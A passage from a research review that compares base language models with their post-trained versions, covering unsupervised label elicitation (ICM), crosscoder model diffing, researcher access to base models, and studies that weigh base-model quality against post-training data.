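4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by some amount, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the amount grows and as the search goes on.

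The fourth step prevents the search from settling too early on a poor set. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and a 21% chance at the thousandth.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on these labels, and compared the results with training on other labels. The percentages of correct judgements were:

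| Task | Correct or human labels | ICM | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this arithmetic solution right? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

The first column uses verified labels except in the third row, where the labels came from crowd workers. The last task stands in for superhuman ability because people scored only about 60% on it. The researchers found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the method on files that contained no labels. One researcher also reproduced the findings on the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code.

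The researchers also tried ICM on the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a variant of it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then used the reward model to train an assistant. They trained a second assistant the same way, using Anthropic's production-quality human labels. The two assistants did equally well on average, with the ICM version ahead on chat and safety and behind on mathematics and code. Another of Anthropic's reward models scored them, so the result shows agreement with the company's existing standards and doesn't test whether those standards are right.

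*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to start from a pretrained model. It treats coherence as a preference for behaviour that the starting model can describe in few bits. Its guarantee is tightest when the starting model is closest to the process that generated the data, and a model trained on most of the text people have written is the closest available.

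ICM can only find concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. It is more worrying when the wrong concept stands out more than the right one. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues gave pretrained Llama models political statements and asked which were true. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. The methods also struggled when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, and when some questions had no definite answer. They didn't test ICM, but they did test a method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

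This is a serious problem for the intended use. On questions that nobody can check, a base model could label everything according to "what educated people believe", a coherent concept that is prominent in pretraining text. Researchers would have no easy way of noticing.

### Comparing what goes on inside

Researchers can also compare the internal activity of a base model and its derivative. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one list of features for both models and gives each feature a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector has almost no length in the base model, the feature seems to be new in the derivative.

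*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that many features that seem new in a chat model were already in its base model. The standard crosscoder, which penalises long directions, identified 3,176 features as belonging only to the chat model, but a check showed that the base model carried much the same information for most of them. The crosscoder could reduce its penalty by recording a shared concept as if only one model had it. A version that instead limits how many features can be active at once found more features specific to the chat model, and most of those it labelled as chat-only passed the same check.

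Studies that count new features can therefore overstate what post-training adds. Comparing base models with their fine-tunes is still useful, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) credits it with revealing mechanisms behind emergent misalignment. That study itself compares models from different families. It finds, for example, a feature in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and has no counterpart in Llama. Comparing families can reveal such a difference, but researchers need the models from before and after each training stage to tell where it arose.

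### Finding the stage where a behaviour began

The post-trained versions of Llama that West and Potts used allow a comparison of this kind, because three of them come from successive stages of one recipe, Tülu 3. The models played two games against a program that knew the probability of each of their moves and chose the best reply. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost, for models with 70 billion weights:

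| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |

SFT caused much of the decline in hide and seek but less of it in rock paper scissors, DPO made both worse, and reinforcement learning changed little. SFT evidently made the model more predictable here but did little harm to calibration in the Mistral lineage, so "post-training" is too broad a label for the cause of either change.

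When a developer releases every checkpoint along with the training data, researchers can run the same test on dozens of checkpoints to see whether a behaviour appears gradually or suddenly, then look at the text the model was trained on in between. They can also restart training from one checkpoint with a single ingredient removed, which gives much better evidence of cause than timing alone. For Olmo 3, repeating midtraining takes less than 2% of the tokens that pretraining took. Tice and colleagues used a similar method, adding documents about AI at different stages of training, but they had to train the models themselves.

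Answer format and the learning rate can still mislead researchers, as they do in comparisons between base models. Most developers also release checkpoints from only one training run, so a sudden change could be due to chance in that run.

### Which base models researchers can get

The ten models in Yu and colleagues' study are a fair sample of the large base models available in 2026:

| Developer | Public base models |
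|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4.5-Air |
| Tencent | Hy3 Preview |
| Google | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |

Gaps in what developers release limit some research. Binz and colleagues note that Alibaba hasn't released the larger base models of its latest Qwen generations. Their best predictor of human behaviour was therefore an older model, and they couldn't test whether a large new one would be better. Researchers who want to trace a behaviour back through pretraining depend on fully open projects such as Olmo and K2 Horizon, which came out in September 2026.

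OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base versions of their closed frontier models, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment that tested ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained version. Most of the people who ran it worked at Anthropic.

The case for giving researchers access to base models is that they currently have to rely on a company's own account of what its post-training did. With the base model, they could check whether an assistant's honesty or overconfidence came from pretraining. They could also test supervision methods on the models those methods are meant for.

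Developers have reasons to refuse researchers access to base models. A base model hasn't learned to turn down dangerous requests, and West and Potts, who argue for the value of base models, say they don't want large, untested ones made generally available. A company can't take back weights once it publishes them, and someone could steal any extra copy it shares. Running a second large model for a few hundred researchers also takes hardware and staff time that would otherwise serve paying customers.

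The misuse argument is much weaker when a company has already published the assistant's weights, because anyone can fine-tune away most of its refusals. For closed models, misuse is a real concern, but a company could let approved researchers send prompts to a base model on its own servers and log what they do. OpenAI has allowed some outside use like this by letting academics test the base version of GPT-4. If the server also returned probabilities, researchers could measure calibration and how well the model predicts people. Weak-to-strong experiments would also require fine-tuning, and feature comparison would require access to the model's internal activity, which companies are likely to guard more closely.

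### From small open models to frontier models

Without such access, researchers have to judge how far results from open models apply to closed ones. The differences between base models and their derivatives seem fairly robust. Calibration got worse in all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, from 4 to 70 billion weights, though the decline was smaller in the larger model of each family. The loss of randomness didn't shrink with size. The 70-billion-weight Llamas chose single numbers less evenly than the 8-billion-weight ones. Frontier models also get far more post-training than these models did, and if the trend across Qwen generations is a guide, they could lose more human-likeness than most of the open models studied so far.

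Methods for changing a model's behaviour have a more mixed record. ICM worked better on the 70-billion-weight Llama than on the smaller one, and then worked on Claude. The methods Claude's agents developed for a small Qwen model apparently didn't carry over, and OpenAI found weaker effects than Tice and colleagues when it tested alignment documents on a larger model. A method tuned on one small base model may depend on peculiarities of that model, so its success there is a reason to try it on a frontier model but only weak evidence that it will work.

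## Does the base or the post-training data matter more?

A developer with a limited budget can look for a better base model or collect better post-training data, and researchers disagree about which matters more. Comparing finished models can't settle the question, because models from two companies usually differ in their base, their post-training data and the skill of the people who trained them.

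### A fair test

The simplest fair test uses two base models and two post-training datasets. The researcher trains each base on each dataset, which gives four models, and tests them all in the same way. Let sᵢⱼ be the score of base i after training on dataset j. The second base then beats the first by s₂₁ − s₁₁ on one dataset and by s₂₂ − s₁₂ on the other. The difference between these two gains is the interaction:

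$$I = (s_{22}-s_{12})-(s_{21}-s_{11})$$

If I is close to zero, the better base adds about the same number of points whichever dataset the developer uses, so the developer can compare that gain with the gain from better data. If I is large, the gain from the better base depends on the dataset, and the gain from better data depends on the base.

The result also depends on which bases and datasets the researcher picks. Comparing a tiny model with a huge one will make the base look decisive, and comparing careful solutions with careless ones will make the data look decisive. Ideally, switching bases would cost about as much as switching datasets, and the researcher would run each combination several times to see how much of the difference is chance. None of the studies described here meets all these conditions.

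### The argument for better bases

The best-known argument that the base matters more comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Many developers at the time hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning an open model on its answers. To test whether this worked, Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had posted online.

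Crowd workers rated about 70% of the responses from the best model trained to imitate ChatGPT as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On tests of knowledge and programming, however, the imitation models did no better than their own base models. Using a larger base model improved their results, but adding more imitation data did not. In one example, the best imitation model answered a technical question with the same layout as ChatGPT, an overview followed by a list and a summary, but the content was wrong. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from imitating closed models.

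This experiment varied the base much more than the data. Gudibande and colleagues used size as a stand-in for the quality of the base, but LLaMA 13B differs from GPT-2 in much more than size. In the main experiments they varied only the amount of data, not its kind. The result was different when they used another kind of data. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers similar to those in Natural Questions, one of the knowledge tests, and training on these brought LLaMA's accuracy on that test close to ChatGPT's.

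In 2023, developers mostly copied a stronger model's finished answers, but they now often train on its reasoning traces. They also use far more data. Gudibande and colleagues thought that matching ChatGPT broadly from a weak base would take a dataset much closer in size to the pretraining data, and they weren't sure it would be worth the effort. In 2026, NVIDIA fine-tuned each of three models on 16.8 billion tokens for a single experiment, more than 100 times the largest amount in Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 study.

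### The same data on different bases

That experiment was part of NVIDIA's work on predicting which base models will become good agents. Yu and colleagues trained the three bases on the same internal data for 1,000 steps. The percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved, compared with the published scores of the developers' own finished versions, were:

| Base model | Same NVIDIA training | Developer's own version | Difference |
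|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 28.5 | 38.8 | 10.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 53.1 | 60.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2 | 69.2 | 8.0 |

With the same post-training, the best and worst bases were 32.7 points apart, while the two recipes for any one base differed by 7 to 10 points. The base therefore seems three or four times as important, but this conclusion depends heavily on including Nano. Nemotron 3 Super and Qwen3.5 were only 8.1 points apart, about the same as the difference between recipes. The recipes may also have been unusually similar in quality, because experienced teams designed all of them. The published scores came from different test software and settings, which could account for some of the difference between recipes.

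Size can't explain the largest gap, because Nano and the Qwen model have about 30 and 35 billion weights, and each uses about 3 billion of them per token. A more likely cause is their training data before post-training. When the bases, without any post-training, took over other models' runs at the decisive step on a similar set of tasks, the Qwen base completed 46.9% of the repairs within 32 attempts and the Nano base 13.1%. The Qwen base's midtraining may therefore have included more examples of agents' work. If it did, some of the base's apparent advantage comes from data that another developer would have kept for post-training.

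The same two bases come out much closer on other tests. *No Second Run* (2026), a report from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, describes a new base model called 801-30B-A3B. The team fine-tuned it and five other bases on the same 6.33 billion tokens, without reinforcement learning. Some of the resulting scores, in per cent, were:

| Base model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v6 (competition programming) | SimpleQA Verified (facts) |
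|---|---|---|---|---|
| 801-30B-A3B | 95.8 | 86.8 | 66.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 96.0 | 87.6 | 72.0 | 12.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.0 | 81.3 | 64.2 | 9.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 94.6 | 78.7 | 68.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.6 | 82.3 | 62.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 93.8 | 45.7 | 41.4 | 10.2 |

Nano was only about 4 points behind Qwen3.5 in competition programming, and all six models were within about 2 points of one another in school arithmetic. But on factual questions, 801 scored almost three times as high as the next model, and training on the same data did not narrow that gap. The 2023 argument for better bases seems to be best supported for factual knowledge.

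The 801 team tested its own model with fine-tuning data it chose, so outsiders should repeat the comparison. The team removed pretraining text that shared runs of words with the SimpleQA questions, but this kind of filter can miss paraphrases. Gemma's low scores may partly reflect its difficulty in following instructions, which a short round of fine-tuning might not have fixed.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) found an even larger effect of the starting model. They selected 817 difficult mathematics problems with detailed solutions and fine-tuned two 32-billion-weight Qwen models on them. The newer model, Qwen2.5, then scored 57.1% on the 2024 AIME competition, while the older Qwen1.5 scored 10.0%. Ye and colleagues think a few examples are enough when a model has already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that the examples mainly show it how to use that knowledge.

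But both starting models had already been post-trained as assistants, so the 47-point gap also includes any improvement in Alibaba's post-training. Training both on the same examples may also have favoured the newer model. Ye and colleagues had first discarded problems that another Qwen2.5 model could solve in a few attempts. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), an example's difficulty depends on the base model, and the useful examples are those the model solves only some of the time. The remaining problems could therefore have been too hard for Qwen1.5 to learn much from.

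### Different data on the same base

The same study can equally support the opposite conclusion, that the data matters more. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen2.5 model on about 100 times as many examples from an older collection, NuminaMath, it scored only 6.5% on AIME. This was 50.6 points lower than with the smaller dataset, a slightly larger difference than changing the model had made.

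Public base models let different groups run this kind of test without coordinating. The models in *Tulu 3* (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 bases, so any difference between them and Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct models of the same size must come from post-training. For example, Meta's version favours the number 7 more strongly. Lambert's OLMoE example similarly compares two recipes on essentially the same base. But these comparisons change the whole recipe, including the preference training and reinforcement learning, so they can't isolate the effect of the data.

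Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, did isolate it. They trained several 8-billion-weight models from scratch on a trillion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on different sets of worked problems. One set was very large and varied, with answers of uneven quality. Another was a much smaller set of 1.2 million examples with long reasoning traces from strong models, which Guha, Marten and colleagues had compiled for *OpenThoughts* (2025). For a base that had seen the large set in pretraining, the average scores after fine-tuning were:

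| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics | Science | Code | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, mixed quality | 28.4 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 57.6 | 32.8 |
| Twice as much of the same | 23.5 | 39.7 | 11.8 | 57.1 | 33.0 |
| Only its long answers | 61.0 | 47.3 | 22.5 | 39.9 | 42.7 |
| Small, high quality | 60.8 | 50.7 | 28.6 | 46.8 | 46.7 |

Doubling the amount of data changed the average score by only 0.2 points. Keeping only answers longer than 4,096 tokens raised the average by almost 10 points and more than doubled the mathematics score, although all of those answers came from the original set. The long answers probably trained the model to reason at length before answering. They also lowered its instruction-following score by nearly 18 points, so a developer who wanted precise instruction following would have ranked these datasets in almost the reverse order.

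### Reasoning data early and late

Akter and colleagues also varied the base model. They pretrained one model without reasoning data and three with reasoning data as 20% of the tokens, taken from the large set, the small set or both. They then fine-tuned all four in the same ways, which comes close to the fair test described above.

They don't print the plain base's score on every fine-tuning set, but one can work it out approximately. Its average over the fine-tuning experiments was 26.6, and it scored 29.9 on the high-quality set. The corresponding average for the other bases is the mean of their results on three fine-tuning sets. If the same is true of the plain base, it must have averaged about 25.0 on the other two, which were both large and of mixed quality:

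| Base model | Mixed-quality fine-tuning data | High-quality fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data in pretraining | about 25.0 | 29.9 |
| Reasoning data in pretraining (average of three) | 31.4 | 45.0 |

The better bases added 6.4 points with mixed-quality data and 15.1 with high-quality data, an interaction of 8.7 points. The better data added about 5 points on the plain base and 13.6 on the better bases. In this experiment the base and the data mattered about equally, and nearly half of the total improvement came only when a model had both a better base and better data. In NVIDIA's three-base experiment, by contrast, the gap between recipes was roughly the same on each base, so the two effects were roughly additive.

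Akter and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that fine-tuning can't make up for a lack of reasoning data in pretraining. Their evidence is that doubling the fine-tuning data for the plain base raised its score only to 34.0, while the weakest of the other bases scored 37.3 with the ordinary amount. Judging by the scores, the doubled data was probably the high-quality set, in which case it closed more than half of the gap. Another doubling might have closed the rest. The best base scored 51.0, but its pretraining included about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. Doubling the fine-tuning data doesn't match that amount, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the advantage came from adding reasoning data early or from adding more of it.

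They also report that the best base's lead over the plain one kept growing during reinforcement learning, but their results imply that it shrank slightly, from about 21 points to 18.7 on the same eight tests. Some of the lead may reflect answers that the plain model left unfinished or wrote in the wrong format. Its average on MMLU and a harder version of MMLU fell from 47 before post-training to 39 after it, and post-training seems unlikely to have erased so much knowledge.

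The experiment gives another reason not to judge a base model by its scores before post-training. Adding the small high-quality set to the large one in pretraining left the base model's average score unchanged at 64.1. After fine-tuning on the high-quality set, the model that had also been pretrained on it scored 4.3 points higher than the one that had not. The researchers call this a latent effect of good data. A simpler explanation is that this model had more training on the fine-tuning examples, because they were also in its pretraining data.

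*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) points to the opposite interaction. It compared LIMO's examples with ones from OpenThoughts, and the advantage of LIMO's examples shrank in more capable models. A better base could make good data more valuable when the model needs some background to learn from difficult solutions, but less valuable when the model is strong enough to learn from mediocre ones or already does well on the test. The two studies also use different standards of quality. OpenThoughts supplied the high-quality data in one and the low-quality data in the other, although they may have used different versions of it.

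### A theory of what each stage needs

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) explains mathematically why good pretraining data and good fine-tuning data might differ. It studies a single simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens. The layer's task is to work out the linear formula that connects inputs to outputs from example pairs.

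The inputs vary in many directions, and pretraining covers some of these better than others. Let σ_pre be the variance of the inputs along one direction in pretraining and σ_test their variance in the final test. When prompts are long, the pretrained model's error along that direction is approximately

$$\left(1-\frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}}\right)^2$$

If the variance is 1 in both pretraining and the test, the error is zero. If it is 0.1 in pretraining and 1.1 in the test, the error is (1 − 11)², or 100. The best fine-tuning examples therefore vary along the directions in which the pretraining data varied little, and these examples are hard for the pretrained model. Additional examples can do harm, because each one lets fine-tuning replace the pretrained solution along one more direction, where that solution may already have been right.

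Javanmard and colleagues conclude that pretraining data should be balanced across subjects and that fine-tuning works best with a small set of hard examples. They find that reinforcement learning needs a large set of problems that aren't too hard for the model. They confirmed the results on larger networks with GPT-2's design, though still on the formula-finding task.

The theory models reinforcement learning as training directly on correct final answers. This involves no sampling, so it leaves out the most important limit that a base model sets in practice, which is whether any of its attempts succeed. The theory also isn't independent support for Akter and colleagues, because it was developed to explain findings like theirs. Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores in mathematics and coding kept rising with up to several thousand fine-tuning examples, so a larger set isn't harmful in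 general. The theory suggests only that extra examples do harm when they overwrite something the model already does well.

### Learning aptitude

Most of these studies compare models after a single amount of post-training. *No Second Run* instead measures how quickly each base improves, which its developers call learning aptitude. They fine-tune several bases on the same data for one kind of task, test them at intervals, and fit a line to each base's scores:

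$$s(N) = b + k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

N is the amount of post-training data so far, and N₀ is the amount at the first test. The intercept b is the fitted score at N₀, and the slope k is the number of points the model gains each time the data increases tenfold.

The developers compared 801 with Qwen3-30B-A3B on BFCL, which tests whether a model can call software tools correctly. At the first test, after 55 training steps, 801 scored 31.3 and Qwen3 scored 40.0. But 801 gained 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in data, compared with 3.3 for Qwen3, and it led at every test from step 697 onwards. At step 3,485, 801 scored 48.7 and Qwen3 scored 46.3.

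On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, 801 started higher than Qwen3 and learned faster. After 1,922 steps, 801 scored 43.4 and Qwen3 scored 8.8. Part of this difference is probably due to familiarity, since the last stage of 801's pretraining included many recorded runs by software agents. Faster improvement on a benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at learning in general.

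The straight line is also only a rough description. With these slopes, two lines starting at the first BFCL scores would cross at around step 2,450, long after 801 actually took the lead. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3 scored zero on the first three tests, a pattern no rising line fits well. The line must eventually fail for any model, because scores can't exceed 100.

Even so, the formula is useful for seeing why studies disagree. Suppose base A has b = 40 and k = 5, and base B has b = 30 and k = 12. B starts 10 points behind but gains 7 more for every tenfold increase in data, so it catches up when log₁₀(N/N₀) = 10/7, or at about 27 times the initial amount:

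| Amount of post-training data | Base A | Base B |
|---|---|---|
| N₀ | 40 | 30 |
| 10 × N₀ | 45 | 42 |
| 27 × N₀ | 47.2 | 47.2 |
| 100 × N₀ | 50 | 54 |
| 1,000 × N₀ | 55 | 66 |

Three researchers could measure correctly and still reach different conclusions about the bases. One who used the initial amount would find A clearly better, one who used 27 times as much would find no difference, and one who used 1,000 times as much would find B clearly better.

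### Budget, range and target

For a developer choosing between A and B, the budget matters more than any general ranking of bases. With enough data for 10 times the initial amount, A is the better choice, and with enough for 100 times, B is. The target score matters in the same way. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of data that a base needs to reach a score s*:

$$N^{*} = N_0\cdot 10^{(s^{*}-b)/k}$$

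To reach 45, A needs 10 times the initial amount of data and B needs about 18 times. To reach 60, A needs 10,000 times the initial amount and B needs about 316 times. If nobody can collect 10,000 times as much suitable data, then in practice the base determines whether the model can reach 60.

How much the base seems to matter also depends on the range of bases compared. After the same fine-tuning, five of the six bases in *No Second Run* were within 5.5 points of one another on the average of 13 common tests, but including the sixth, Gemma, widens the range to about 20 points. The choice of base will therefore seem less important to a developer choosing among the best open models of one size than to someone comparing every model released since GPT-2. How much the fine-tuning data seems to matter likewise depends on which datasets are compared. Akter and colleagues' results would have suggested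 that the data hardly matters if they had only doubled the large set, and that it matters a great deal if they had only compared the large set with the small one.

Cost also affects the decision, but the studies rarely account for it. The 801 team trained its base on 11.8 trillion tokens and fine-tuned it on 6.33 billion, about 0.05% as many. Improving the fine-tuning data is usually much cheaper than training another base, even if it raises scores less. But a developer who uses open models can often switch to a better base at almost no extra cost, because another company has already paid for the pretraining.

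Fewer studies have made this comparison for character than for ability. Tice and colleagues and OpenAI each varied only the earlier text, and their results differ on how much of its effect survives post-training. Baines and colleagues also varied the later training, and found that its method, or even a few contradictory examples, could determine how much the earlier text mattered. A few examples can be enough to switch a model between two ways of acting that it already knows, but they can't supply the thousands of separate facts needed for a test like SimpleQA.
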